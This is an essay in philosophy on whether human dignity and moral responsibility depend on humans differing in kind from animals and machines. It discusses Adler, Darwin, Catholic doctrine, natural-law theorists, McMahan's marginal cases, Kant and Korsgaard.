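# Human distinctiveness and human responsibility: whether dignity and moral responsibility require that humans be unique in kind

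## The question and the distinctions it needs

Human dignity, in the modern sense, is a worth or standing that every human being has equally, without having earned it, and that others ought to respect. Before about 1830 to 1850, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, writers mostly used the word for high rank. By 1948 the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could take the "inherent dignity" of every human being as their starting point. To be morally responsible for an action is to be an appropriate target of praise, blame or a demand to answer for it. Most people think that ordinary adults have both dignity and responsibility, and that dogs and machines lack them, or at least don't have them in full.

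A long line of philosophers and theologians has explained this by what humans are. Their reasoning comes down to a short argument:

1. Humans alone have full dignity and full moral responsibility.
2. Only a difference in kind between humans and all other beings could ground this.
3. So humans differ in kind from all other beings, and if they did not, human dignity and responsibility would fall.

Philosophers use "ontological uniqueness" for the claim that humans alone have a nature different in kind from that of every other being. Most of the dispute is about the premise that dignity requires such uniqueness. A believer in dignity can use this premise to argue that humans have a special nature, and a sceptic about special natures can use it to argue that dignity is an illusion.

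### What others owe humans and what humans owe

The argument combines the question of what others owe to humans with the question of what humans owe. The first concerns humans as moral patients, or beings that others can wrong. A moral patient has moral status, which means its interests or claims count morally for its own sake. The second concerns humans as moral agents, or beings that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can fairly hold responsible.

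An infant is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Neglecting a three-month-old wrongs the baby, but nobody blames the baby for anything. A company is closer to the reverse. The law gives it legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, so a court can order it to pay for an oil spill. The public can also condemn it for the spill. But almost nobody thinks a company matters for its own sake. Owners who close one may wrong its staff or creditors, but hardly the company itself. Philosophers dispute whether a company is a moral agent or only a label for the people who run it. If it is only a label, the example is weaker, but it still shows that the law can assign duties to something without assigning it worth.

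A feature that explains responsibility may not explain dignity. Darwin, in *The Descent of Man*, defined a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them. This ability is a plausible condition for blame, but making it a condition for dignity would exclude every baby, and most defenders of human dignity want to include babies. As Pablo Gilabert reports in *Inclusive Dignity*, the political philosopher Will Kymlicka raises this difficulty for theories that base human rights on language or moral autonomy. He objects that many infants, elderly people and people with cognitive disabilities lack these features at the level such theories assume, although the practice of human rights firmly protects them.

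### Three ways to differ

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler gave the phrase "different in kind" its most careful treatment in six lectures (1966–67) and a book (1967). His clearest definitions come from a later chapter, reissued as Adler (2020), *Intellect*. Two things differ in degree when both have a property but one has more of it, as when one runway is longer than another. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as vertebrates have backbones and invertebrates do not. As Adler noted in *The continuity of nature, part 1* (1966), an intermediate is always possible between things that differ in degree, but it is impossible where the difference in kind is real.

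Adler then divided differences in kind into superficial and radical ones. He used water to illustrate the first. Ice, liquid water and steam are chemically the same and differ only in the motion of their molecules, which varies by degrees. Yet they seem like three kinds of stuff, because a person can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale steam, and water that is heated steadily boils at a certain point. Adler called such a difference superficial because a difference of degree underlies it, not because it is trivial. A radical difference in kind has no underlying difference of degree. Adler declined to give an example from the rest of nature because he expected that someone would find the underlying scale of any example he picked. If humans differ radically from other animals, he wrote, theirs is "the one and only breach in the continuity of nature".

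From the evidence available in 1966, Adler concluded, subject to revision, that humans differ in kind, because only humans make sentences. He argued that sentences are evidence of conceptual thought, the understanding of what a sort of thing is like even when no example of it is in view. Both sides agree that conceptual thought needs a brain. In *Man and machine, part 1* (1966), Adler explained that whether the difference is superficial or radical depends on whether a brain is enough for conceptual thought. The difference is superficial if a brain is enough, since human brains have then only passed a threshold of size and complexity, and radical if conceptual thought also needs something immaterial.

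Adler took his argument for the immaterial factor from Aristotle and Aquinas. We use concepts to grasp what is universal, such as triangularity rather than a particular triangle. Whatever exists in matter exists as an individual, so concepts cannot exist in matter, and no brain can fully account for them. Adler admitted that this argument was unlikely to persuade materialists, and he looked for a test they would accept.

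### A machine that converses

Adler took his test from Descartes, who had said that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to reply suitably to whatever anyone said in its presence. The mathematician Alan Turing had turned this into a game. A person and a machine sit behind a screen and answer typed questions, which they may answer with lies, and an interrogator tries to tell which is which. Guessing would succeed half the time. In his August 1967 lecture, reprinted as Adler (2007), *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, Adler wanted a success rate of 85 or 90 per cent before he would grant that an interrogator was doing more than guessing.

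In *Man and machine, part 2*, Adler ruled out computers whose programmers had fixed their performance in advance. He asked for a machine that started with only "infant programming", a few built-in connections like those of a newborn, and then learned English and learned to converse in it. The machine could work differently from a brain as long as it matched the result, just as aeroplanes fly by different means than birds do.

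Success in building the machine would be decisive, because the builders would know that every part they had put in was material. Unless something immaterial had entered unnoticed, it would follow that matter can think and that the human difference is superficial. Failure could always be due to poor engineering, though repeated failure would make the immaterial factor more credible. Talking animals would not settle the question. The dolphin researcher John Lilly hoped to hold conversations with bottlenose dolphins, but Adler pointed out that if he succeeded, the dolphins might have an immaterial factor too. Adler expected the machines to provide an answer within fifty to a hundred and fifty years.

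Machines that converse fluently in English are now everyday products. They learn from text and do not follow a script for each reply, which is close to what Adler asked for, although learning from billions of human sentences is very different from how an infant learns. A defender of the immaterial factor can still object that a machine may produce the right sentences without having any concepts, so its success proves nothing about people. But Adler inferred from human speech that humans think conceptually, and he denied that animals do because they lack speech. Anyone who rejects that inference for machines needs some other reason to accept it for humans.

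### What Adler thought depended on the answer

Adler's best argument that human dignity requires a difference in kind is his account of what would follow without one. If humans differ from other animals only in degree, he argued, no sharp line divides persons from things. If greater ability justifies people in harnessing and eating animals, it would equally justify abler people in using less able ones. He recalled a Nazi decree that declared the gap between "superior races" and the lowest humans wider than the gap between the lowest humans and the highest monkeys. He also imagined a future elite who measure ability accurately and decide, in an emergency, to exterminate the less able half of mankind. He asked what would be wrong with that in principle.

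One could answer that all humans belong to the same species. Adler, in *The difference it makes, part 1* (1966), called this a rationalisation, because an oppressor can equally grant the common species and then appeal to superiority within it. He is right that species membership alone looks arbitrary. But he wrote as if any alternative to a difference in kind were an excuse, and some alternatives are principled. Henry Shue and James Nickel, for instance, ground human rights in basic interests, such as security and subsistence, and in the standard threats to them. Their principle condemns the elite's plan without any claim about how humans differ from animals. It also applies to animals to some extent, so it does not establish the argument's first premise, that full standing belongs to humans alone. Gilabert adds that an interest is not enough by itself to create a right, since not every interest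 gives its holder a claim on others.

Adler gave two different answers about the middle possibility, a superficial difference in kind. In 1966 he allowed that a wholly material human would not be a person in Kant's strict sense, because on most accounts a purely mechanical system cannot have free choice. But he thought the ability to converse and to give and receive reasons would still distinguish persons from things, and that humans would keep their dignity. A year later he held that free choice requires an immaterial factor, that moral responsibility requires free choice, and that only a radical difference in kind gives a factual basis for treating humans as equals and animals as things.

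The milder position separates dignity from responsibility, and the harder one reconnects them through the premise that free choice requires a non-physical cause. Adler presented this premise as the best understanding of free will, but many philosophers reject it, and without it his conclusion about responsibility does not follow. His wavering also shows that the argument is ambiguous. If a superficial difference in kind is enough to ground dignity, a materialist can accept all three lines of the argument. The argument proves something remarkable about human nature only if "difference in kind" means a radical difference, so its second premise needs defending in that sense.

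### Darwin's claim

Darwin had already taken the position that Adler feared most. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he wrote that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals is "one of degree and not of kind". His evidence was that love, memory, curiosity, imitation and reason all occur in animals, often in an early form and sometimes in a well-developed one. He still called the gap immense, and imagined an ape admitting that it had used stones to crack nuts but had never thought of shaping one into a tool.

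In the same passage, which Tufts University reproduces, Darwin says it is extremely doubtful that general concepts or self-consciousness belong to humans alone. He concedes that if they do, they are probably by-products of other highly advanced faculties, and mainly of the long use of language. In Adler's terms, that would be a superficial difference in kind. Darwin could therefore accept that humans have something no other animal has, as long as the underlying faculties differ only in degree.

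Darwin treated morality the same way. He considered the moral sense by far the most important difference between humans and animals, yet he thought that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect came near the human level. That conscience might be strange to us. For example, if people were raised under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Darwin held that only humans certainly count as moral beings, because he saw no evidence that animals can look back on their motives and judge them. When a Newfoundland dog drags a child out of the water, people do not call it moral conduct. Darwin thus kept moral agency for humans, at least provisionally, while denying that they differ radically from other animals. Anyone who thinks these views are incompatible has to explain why a capacity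 that developed gradually cannot support real responsibility.

In Adler's account of Darwin's theory, species look like separate kinds because the varieties between them died out, much as a rainbow with some bands blacked out would look like a set of unconnected colours. If the same is true of minds, the width of the gap between people and apes is partly an accident of extinction, which makes it an odd basis for human worth.

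### Whether worth has to be exclusive

Suppose biologists establish that whales reason, deliberate and keep promises as well as people do. The question is whether human beings would then be worth less.

Someone who says yes treats dignity as a positional good, which has value only while others lack it. Noble rank was a good of this kind, since aristocrats ranked high only if peasants ranked below them. Gilabert suggests that this history tempts defenders of human rights, having raised every human being to high rank, to look for some other creature to place below. The political theorist George Kateb comes close to such a view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as calling humans "the highest species on earth—so far", and he makes that supremacy part of what dignity is. If worth depends on exclusiveness, then uniqueness itself is the ground, and a discovery in the Pacific could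 weaken a prisoner's claim against torture, which is very hard to believe.

A defender of exclusive dignity may try to avoid this result by arguing that whales cannot have dignity, so if they can deliberate, deliberation is not what gives humans dignity. Gilabert rightly calls this question-begging, because it assumes from the start that whales lack dignity, which is the point in dispute.

If the answer is no, anyone who has the capacity has worth because of it. The whales would have this worth too, and humans would lose none of theirs. Adler himself gave this answer in 1966, saying that if dolphins or certain robots proved to be persons in the sense in which humans are, they would have dignity and people would have obligations towards them. Gilabert welcomes such extensions as moral progress, and compares them with Condorcet's argument that women belong in politics because they can reason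 about public matters as men can. On this answer, the word "alone" in the first premise only describes who has the capacity at present. Humans would not need to be unique, but they and the whales might still differ in kind from all other creatures, by having something the others wholly lack.

The philosopher Remy Debes makes a good case that a theory of dignity must find a distinctive value that humans have, but not necessarily one that *only* humans have (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This value must also differ from usefulness or merit. If rationality were the best ground for dignity, nobody should give it up on learning that chimpanzees, whales or Martians were also rational. Someone could still define dignity as what sets humans apart. Rolston (2008), in *Human Uniqueness and Human Dignity*, called it "a core concept getting at what is distinctively human". But reserving the word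 for humans would achieve little, because a rational whale would still have whatever made rational humans worth respecting, and people would owe it the same respect under another name.

### Four replies

One reply is to accept the argument and defend a radical difference between humans and everything else. Many religious thinkers do this, including those in the Catholic tradition, which distinguishes several senses of dignity and traces the basic one to human nature and to God. They can explain why every human being counts, including infants, if they can show that this special nature exists, which they can no longer do by pointing to our ability to converse.

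The other replies deny that dignity and responsibility need a radical difference. On a threshold view, every being past a certain point on a scale has full and equal standing. Philosophers call being past such a point a range property. Adler's milder position of 1966 is a threshold view. Defenders of these views have to explain why differences above the threshold do not matter when differences across it matter so much, and what standing infants below it have.

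A defender of degrees rejects a sharp dividing line and lets standing, responsibility, or both vary with the underlying capacities. This fits easily with Darwin's view of the mind, and it matches much of how people already assign blame to children. But applying it to dignity raises Adler's problem of an elite with higher standing than other people, so its defenders must find another way to protect the people with the least of these capacities.

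On the relational account, the ground lies in a being's actual or possible relationships as well as its own characteristics. In his 1966 lecture, Adler quoted an example from Wilfrid Sellars, who held that to think of someone as a person is to think of oneself and that person as bound together in a network of rights and duties. An infant can belong to such a network from birth. It is hard to say who can belong and who decides. Sellars limited the community, at its widest, to those with whom one can have meaningful discourse, so membership still depends on a capacity.

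## Dignity from human nature and from God

The most direct way to give every human being equal dignity is to base it on human nature, regardless of what each person can do. A newborn, a woman with advanced dementia and a man in a coma are as fully human as a judge. If dignity depends on being human, they have as much of it as the judge, and no illness, crime or failure can take it away. Unlike theories that start from reasoning or self-control, this one needs no further premise to protect these people.

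### The Catholic statement

The Catholic Church has set out this position in two recent documents. *Dignitas Infinita* (2024) is a declaration by the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican office that oversees doctrine. Leo XIV (2026) restated the position in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal teaching letter) on protecting human beings in the age of artificial intelligence. He writes that dignity does not depend on a person's abilities, wealth or position, or on whether their choices were right or wrong. He finds particularly insidious the modern ideology that people must earn their worth and that more efficient people are worth more.

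Both the Dicastery and Leo XIV distinguish four senses of "dignity". Moral dignity concerns how people use their freedom, and someone who commits an atrocity can lose it. Social dignity concerns living conditions. Saying that people in extreme poverty live in an undignified way criticises their situation, not them. Existential dignity concerns how people experience their own lives, which can seem worthless to them because of illness, addiction or a violent home. Ontological dignity belongs to people simply because they exist and because God willed, created and loves them, and nothing can reduce it. Separating these senses allows one to say without contradiction that torture violates a prisoner's dignity but does not reduce it. The torture is wrong because the prisoner still has that dignity.

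The distinction also helps resolve a conflict that Meilaender (2007) finds in the Catholic tradition. Thomas Aquinas wrote in the thirteenth century that a man who sins "loses his human dignity" and sinks towards the condition of the beasts. John Paul II wrote in 1995 that not even a murderer loses his dignity. Perhaps Aquinas meant moral dignity and John Paul meant ontological dignity. But Aquinas concluded from this loss that a community may kill a dangerous wrongdoer, whereas the Dicastery now holds that the death penalty violates everyone's dignity regardless of the circumstances. So the Church has changed its teaching as well as its use of the word "dignity", and only the later view makes dignity independent of what people do.

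John Paul II called human dignity infinite when he met people with disabilities, and Leo XIV gives two reasons for the word. God's love, which calls people to friendship with him, is infinite, and it is also unconditional, so we will never find anything that cancels it. The first reason is weak on its own because a boundless love need not make its object boundlessly valuable, just as a child's devotion to a blanket does not make the blanket precious. The second reason is better because it explains what "infinite" means in practice, which is that dignity holds always and without exception. This reading also avoids the problem that if each life had infinite value in the mathematical sense, saving ten people would achieve no more than saving one.

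### Whether being loved by God is a relation

If people have dignity because God loves them, the account looks relational, since being loved is a relation to someone who loves. But the Dicastery also calls dignity intrinsic and explains it with the sixth-century philosopher Boethius's definition of a person as an "individual substance of a rational nature", which describes what humans are in themselves.

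Dignity can come from both human nature and a relation to God. The Dicastery rejects the idea that other people grant someone dignity for their gifts or qualities, because they could then withdraw it. But some relations can't be withdrawn. A woman is her mother's biological daughter from the moment she exists, and remains so even if her mother disowns her. For a believer, the relation to God as creator is just as permanent, and no government can revoke it.

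It is harder to explain why this relation should set humans apart, since God also created everything else. The Dicastery grants that other creatures have a value of their own, and quotes Pope Francis's description of each of them as "willed in its own being", but reserves the concept of dignity for humans. Being willed and created by God therefore cannot be what gives humans a dignity that other creatures lack. Either God loves humans in a special way, or humans have a nature that suits them for a special relationship with God, such as friendship. If dignity comes from God's special love, it is relational after all, and God could give it to other animals too. If it comes from human nature, God's love may explain how people came to have that nature, but their worth depends on the nature itself.

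The Catholic documents contain both the idea that dignity comes from human nature and the idea that it comes from God, and neither the Dicastery nor Leo XIV chooses between them. The choice matters for people who do not believe in God. The Dicastery claims that reason alone can fully recognise human dignity, which is plausible only if dignity rests on something people can discover by examining human beings.

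### Three readings of the image of God

The usual religious account of what makes humans special comes from Genesis, where God creates them in his own image. Theologians disagree about what the image is, and their readings have different implications for human uniqueness.

Aquinas took the image of God to be the intellect, by which humans can know and love God. This requires a difference in kind between humans and creatures without an intellect. It does not require humans to be unique, and Aquinas thought that angels bear God's image more perfectly because their intellect is more perfect. One difficulty is that the image seems faint in people who can barely think. Aquinas could answer that they have an intellectual nature even when they cannot use it, and secular philosophers who base dignity on human nature give a similar answer.

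The twentieth-century Swiss theologian Karl Barth read the image of God as a relationship. The verse about God's image adds that God created humans male and female, and Barth inferred that humans resemble God by existing face to face with another, as an "I" with a "You". God can address them and they can answer. On this reading, whether humans are unique depends on whom God chooses to address. After the flood in Genesis, God makes a covenant with every living creature, so anyone who reserves the image for humans must explain how God's relationship with them differs.

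In *The Liberating Image* (2005), the biblical scholar J. Richard Middleton argues that the image of God is an office. Kings in the ancient Near East could be called the image of a god, which meant that they ruled as his representative. Genesis extends the title to all humans and gives them the task of caring for the earth on God's behalf. An office needs a holder and something to look after, but God could appoint more than one species to it. This reading explains human responsibility well, because officials must answer for what is in their care, but it explains the dignity of infants less well, because infants cannot do the job. One might say that infants hold the office as a child king does, before he can govern. But then they hold it because of their birth, not because they can care for creation.

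The Dicastery understands the image of God as both a relationship and a role, in which man and woman represent God in their mutual love and are called to cherish the world. It says that the image "does not define the soul or its intellectual abilities". It also refers to early Christian writers such as Irenaeus, who distinguished the "image" of God, which everyone keeps, from the "likeness", which can grow as a person responds to God. This distinction allows for both equality and moral growth. None of this requires humans to be unique. The Dicastery also describes the human person as "incomparable to all other entities in the universe", but the doctrine of the image does not establish that further claim.

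### Membership of a rational kind

Lee and George (2008), in *The Nature and Basis of Human Dignity*, reach the Church's conclusion without a premise about God. Patrick Lee and Robert George are American philosophers in the natural law tradition, which derives moral principles from human nature and what fulfils it. George (2022), in *Natural Law and the Recovery of Human Freedom*, likewise holds that belief in human dignity is well founded for anyone who accepts that humans can reason and choose freely. Their argument runs as follows:

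1. People may kill and use some living things, such as wheat and bacteria, but not others, so there must be a line between them that is not arbitrary.
2. The line cannot depend on a feature that comes in degrees, because some humans would then count for more than others, and some animals for more than some humans.
3. So full moral worth must come from being a certain kind of thing.
4. The kind that matters is a being with a rational nature, which means a natural capacity for conceptual thought and free choice.
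5. Every human being has a rational nature for as long as he or she exists, even when unable to use it.
6. So every human being has full and equal moral worth.

Lee and George reject degrees of moral worth, and they criticize the philosopher Peter Singer, who holds that a being counts morally if it can suffer or enjoy things. They argue that if a child had a toothache and a young rat had a slightly worse one, Singer would have to treat the rat first. They say his view also implies that a grown horse would have stronger claims than a newborn who is about to die, and that a genius with rich and complex interests would count for more than an average person. Some philosophers accept these results, but Lee and George find them unacceptable.

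If they are right about these cases, worth should not vary with an ability. This does not yet show that worth comes from a being's nature, because everyone above a threshold of ability could also count equally. But a threshold high enough to exclude the horse would also exclude the newborn, and the appeal to nature is meant to solve that problem.

Lee and George add that we value persons themselves and not only the qualities they have. If a child were merely a container for valuable qualities, it would be fine to kill her whenever this allowed her parents to have two more children. Parents also go on loving a child who loses her abilities. Lee and George therefore think it simplest to say that a person has worth because of the kind of being she is. They concede that someone can, without contradiction, value a woman for her own sake and still believe that she matters in this way only because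 she has a mental life.

Lee and George explain why a *rational* nature matters by starting from how people choose. Anyone who acts for a reason is pursuing some good, and the chain of reasons ends in things worth having for their own sake, such as health, knowledge and friendship. People see these things as good for themselves and for others like them. Lee and George argue that the relevant likeness is the ability, or at least the potential, to shape one's life by reason, since race, sex and age have no bearing on whether a good is worth pursuing. People also claim a right to have other rational beings respect their pursuits, whereas they can only hope that the weather won't disrupt them. Consistency requires them to give the same respect in return.

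This is a good reason to respect everyone who can reason, but it is harder to extend to infants, who make no such demands and could not comply with any. Lee and George include infants because, unlike kittens, they are already developing, under their own internal direction, towards a stage at which they will reason unless something prevents it. Lee and George also deny that differences in intelligence make some people's nature more rational than others'. They compare worth to mortality, which all animals share equally because it comes with being an animal, even though some blend into a forest better than others.

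The argument does not require humans to be unique. Lee and George write that people would owe full moral respect to extraterrestrials, or to another species on earth, if these turned out to have a rational nature. In their view, being human guarantees full worth only because every human has such a nature. The Dicastery, by contrast, calls membership in the human species the only prerequisite for dignity.

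Lee and George need a difference in kind between rational beings and everything else. Like Adler, they hold that knowing what water is differs fundamentally from perceiving some water. They also hold that nothing in a person's past, character or surroundings settles a free choice in advance, and they refer to a "non-material aspect" of human beings. A materialist can still believe that humans have a natural capacity to reason, but if that capacity depends entirely on a brain that evolved in small steps, it is much harder to treat as something a creature either has or wholly lacks.

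### Kateb and the stature of the species

George Kateb offers a secular account of dignity that requires humans to be unique. In *Human Dignity* (2011), he distinguishes the equal status of individuals from the stature of the human species, which he places above all others because he holds that humans alone are partly non-natural. By this he means that their language, inventions and ways of life go far beyond anything their biology fixes in advance, not that they have souls. *Christian Explorations in the Concept of Human Dignity*, from the Christian bioethics centre CBHD, describes dignity in this sense as an existential value rather than a moral one, because it concerns what human beings are, before any question of how others should treat them.

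For Kateb, this stature comes with the task of stewardship, because only humans can study nature, admire it and deliberately look after it. The role resembles the one Middleton finds in Genesis, except that in Kateb's account nobody has appointed humans to it. Kateb complains that scientific accounts which reduce humans to one more part of nature tarnish their dignity by taking away their "commendable uniqueness".

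Kateb also insists that the greatness of the species does not justify ranking people within it. People differ in talent, but he considers it out of order to ask which are "best of breed". This rules out the elite that Adler feared, but Kateb needs a reason for ruling it out. Most people have never composed a symphony or discovered a law of physics, and it is unclear why they should share in the stature that a few others earned. Being a compatriot of Bach does not make a person musical. Kateb could answer that great achievements only display abilities that ordinary people also have, such as language and imagination. But then dignity would rest on those abilities, which vary from person to person and are missing in some.

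Uniqueness adds little to the case for stewardship either. People ought to look after forests and seas because these are worth protecting, and because people can protect them and have done much of the damage. Uniqueness explains only why no other species shares the work at present. Humans would still have the duty if another species became able to help.

### Humans who will never reason

Some human beings will never reason. Anencephalic infants are born without cerebral hemispheres and lack even the capacity for consciousness. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, also considers humans whose mental capacities and potential are comparable to those of an animal. The philosopher Eva Kittay doubts that anyone can be certain that a particular person fits this description. McMahan replies that, because mental capacities depend on the brain, it would be surprising if no human brain developed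 to a point between anencephaly and ordinary personhood. He agrees with the philosopher James Rachels that how we may treat individuals depends on their own characteristics, not on the groups they belong to. If so, it is hard to see why an anencephalic infant should have a higher standing than a chimpanzee.

Many philosophers reply that such an infant still belongs to a rational kind, so her missing hemispheres are a terrible misfortune but do not lower her standing. McMahan calls this the nature-of-the-kind argument, and the earliest version he knows of is in a 1967 essay by Stanley Benn. John Finnis, a natural law theorist, has used it to argue that all human beings are persons. T. M. Scanlon, whose moral theory is secular, holds that we can wrong any being of a kind that is normally able to respond to reasons.

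*The Dignity of Human Life* contains an attractive version of this reply. Saying that a baby is missing much of her brain implies that she should have had it, and the rest of her body supports this. Her lower brain should be supporting the missing part, and her vocal cords should one day help her to speak. No one thinks that a seagull is missing the power of speech. On this view, a dying baby who is too sick to grow up and think is still rational in kind, just as she is still a mammal if she is too sick to feed from her mother.

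McMahan objects that if being human were enough for high standing, nobody would need to mention what normal humans can do. Defenders of the argument mention reasoning because it seems important in a way that human genes do not. But reasoning cannot be essential to being human, because then the infant, who cannot reason, would not be human. If reasoning is only typical of humans, McMahan argues, it is not part of the infant's nature merely because most other humans have it.

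He supports this with a case in which the argument would lower someone's standing. Suppose that humans are born with original sin and deserve hell unless Jesus saves them, but God left original sin out of one woman, who has never heard of Jesus. If she shares the nature of her kind regardless of what she is actually like, God should send her to hell along with everyone else Jesus has not saved. Most people would expect a just God to consider whether she herself was sinful. A defender of the argument can reply that punishment has to fit the individual, whereas people are owed basic respect before they have done anything. This reply weakens the example, but it does not explain why respect should depend on what kind of being someone is.

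It also does not follow that people who should have had an ability should be treated as though they had it. A man blind from birth lacks the sight that humans normally have. This is a reason to help him and to look for a cure, but not to treat him as though he could see. Similarly, the baby's missing brain may be a great misfortune without giving her the standing of someone who can reason.

Lee and George have a better answer because they do not rely on what is typical. They hold that each human being, including this infant, has a rational nature, and that damage can prevent her from using it but cannot remove it. In *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject*, Lee (2017) describes a rational nature as one oriented to conceptual thought and deliberate choice, and he rejects the objection that radically cognitively impaired people lack it. If he is right, the infant has the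 same feature that gives other people their worth, and McMahan's objection fails.

It is then unclear whether such a nature exists in a child whose genes never directed the growth of a brain that could think. No scan or genetic test could find it, so it would have to lie in something non-material or in a human form that belongs to the organism as a whole. Both are serious philosophical positions, but they bring the secular argument close to the religious one. McMahan challenges those who attribute the difference to a soul by asking when souls first appeared in evolution, whether their sudden arrival made any detectable difference, and what happens to a soul when an embryo splits into identical twins.

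### Superchimp

McMahan also imagines Superchimp, a chimpanzee who acquires mental powers like those of a human being. In one version of the case, he loses them and becomes a normal chimpanzee again. He has surely suffered a great loss, yet he has everything a chimpanzee should have. Ross (2020) discusses Superchimp under the "species norm" account of misfortune, on which individuals are unfortunate if they fall below what is normal for their species. The case bears on dignity because the reply about the baby uses the same standard in its claim that she is missing something.

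McMahan makes a similar point about moral standing. If an animal with a genetic anomaly turned out to be self-conscious and autonomous, most people would give it a higher standing than other animals, perhaps one comparable to a human person's. But if standing depends on what is normal for a species, Superchimp has only the standing of a chimpanzee. Scientists could then do to him whatever they may do to other chimpanzees, even while he argued against it, which very few people would accept.

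Lee and George can avoid this result. Anyone who reasons must have the capacity to reason, so they can say that Superchimp has a rational nature, whatever his parents were like. They can also say that an infant's failure to reason does not prove that she lacks the capacity, because something may be blocking it. They can therefore consistently give full standing to both.

Their position is harder to defend if a treatment gave Superchimp his powers. A hypothetical case involves two newborns, an ordinary chimpanzee and a human child whose genes cannot produce a brain capable of thought. A gene therapy would enable either of them to reason, but neither will ever do so without it. Lee and George would have to say that the therapy would heal the child but turn the chimpanzee into a new kind of being, so only the child has full worth before treatment. But the only difference here between healing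 and transforming is the newborn's kind. People who already believe that a kind fixes the nature of each of its members will accept this answer, but it gives others no independent reason to share that belief.

Lawmakers may still have good reasons to base rights on species. A court that tested people's mental capacities before granting them rights would make serious mistakes, and officials could abuse the tests. *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach* (2026) argues that other animals' legal rights should also depend on their species and not on their individual capacities. It criticises rival theories based on sentience, the capacity to feel, for leaving some human beings without protection. Under such a law, Superchimp would have the rights of an ordinary chimpanzee unless legislators made an exception for him. That may be acceptable if courts can apply the rule reliably. But these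 reasons show only that the rule is useful, and a useful rule can treat beings of equal worth differently.

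## Rational self-government and the evidence from animals

Immanuel Kant also grounded dignity in reason, specifically in people's ability to give themselves a moral law and act on it. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard has built on Kant to argue that this ability separates humans from all other animals. Her claim is about what happens in a mind before it acts, so experiments with apes and monkeys have some bearing on it, though less than one might expect.

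### Kant on price and dignity

Kant held in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that everything of value has either a price or a dignity. Something has a price if an equivalent can take its place. Skill and hard work have a market price because they serve people's needs, and an employer who loses one good plumber can hire another. Wit and a lively imagination have what Kant called a fancy price, because people enjoy them. Whatever has dignity is above any price and has no equivalent, so nobody can make up for killing one person by producing another.

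Kant's argument for dignity starts from what it is to have a will. A stone falls according to a law but has no conception of it. Kant wrote that only rational beings can act according to their conception of laws, that is, on principles. Suppose a man needs money and considers borrowing it by promising to repay, although he knows he never will. He can state the principle he would be acting on and ask whether he could will that everyone act on it. He could not, because then nobody would believe such promises. So he ought not to make the promise, however badly he wants the money.

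Kant's argument from this ability to dignity runs roughly as follows:

1. The things people want have worth only because somebody wants them. If all worth were like this, no moral demand could bind people regardless of their desires.
2. So if there is such a demand, something must have a worth that does not depend on desire.
3. Each of us necessarily thinks of our own existence as a rational being in this way, as an end in itself.
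4. The same ground holds for every other rational being, so consistency requires us to treat them as ends too, and never merely as means.
5. A moral demand binds unconditionally only if rational beings give it to themselves. If someone else imposed it, they would need a further motive for obeying, such as hope of a reward.
6. The lawmaking that settles the worth of everything else must itself have a worth beyond comparison. Kant called this self-legislation autonomy, and he made it the ground of dignity.

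The last step is the weakest, since a judge at a dog show decides which dogs win prizes without being a fine specimen herself. Some interpreters think Kant did not need this step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Oliver Sensen's view that Kant never based respect on an inner value that people possess, or used "dignity" to name one. Bader's *The dignity of humanity* likewise treats dignity as a status, which rational beings have because they are the ones for whom a principle must be able to hold universally. The false promise then wrongs the lender because the borrower's principle is one that she and everyone else could not share, and the argument does not require her to have an inner value. This is a better argument, but it leaves a question about those who can suffer under a principle but cannot adopt one.

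Kant's argument is not specific to humans. He said in the preface to the *Groundwork* that the command not to lie holds for every rational being, and in an early work he speculated at length about the inhabitants of other planets. His argument requires a difference in kind between beings that can act on principles and beings that cannot, so any inhabitants of other planets who can act on principles would have dignity too.

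It is less clear whether the argument needs a radical difference in Adler's sense. Kant thought people can neither prove nor disprove that they are free, but that anyone deciding what to do has to assume they are. A creature whose brain evolved in small steps would have to make the same assumption when it deliberated. Kant would have resisted a purely mechanical account of such a creature, but his argument for dignity starts from how the creature must think of itself, which no discovery about its brain would change.

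### From wanting to asking

Korsgaard published "Morality and the Distinctiveness of Human Action" in *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), a book in which several philosophers respond to the primatologist Frans de Waal. Both she and de Waal reject what he called veneer theory, the idea that morality is a thin coating over a selfish nature. According to Protevi's *Study Questions on Frans de Waal, Primates and Philosophers*, she points out that most people do not have to hold back a rampant self-interest to behave decently. She also finds it absurd to say that animals pursue their self-interest, because this would require a mental sophistication that nobody can assume they have. But she disagrees with de Waal about what makes an action moral.

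Korsgaard begins with the purposes of animals. A cat stalking a bird has a purpose and adjusts its movements to achieve it. Animals can be clever in pursuing their purposes, and they differ in how clearly they represent what they are after. But in Korsgaard's view, an animal's purposes come from its desires and emotions, and a cat working out how to get a bird cannot consider whether wanting the bird is a good reason to kill it.

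A human being can also be aware of her reason for acting before she acts. Suppose a woman has written a harsh message to a colleague and, as she is about to send it, notices that she is doing so because she is angry. The anger was already motivating her, but now she knows it as her reason for sending the message.

A person who notices what is moving her to act can ask whether it is a good reason. If she decides that it is not, her judgement can stop her. Korsgaard calls this ability normative self-government. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), she describes it as the capacity to be moved to do something by the thought that one ought to do it, and says she believes that non-rational animals lack it.

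This is why she links self-government to responsibility. Before the woman notices her anger, it moves her to act. Once she notices it, she can refuse to act on it. Her colleague can therefore reasonably demand an explanation if she presses "send", but it would make no sense to ask the cat why it thought killing the bird was justified.

In Korsgaard's account, an action is moral because of the form of its motive. A chimpanzee that puts an arm around the loser of a fight may be moved by sympathy, which is a kind motive. But a man who visits a tedious uncle in hospital is moved by the thought that he should, even if his visit does no more good than the chimpanzee's gesture. No amount of evidence that animals are kind can therefore refute Korsgaard. Researchers would have to show that an animal holds back from something it wants, or does something it does not want to do, *because* it judges that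 it ought to.

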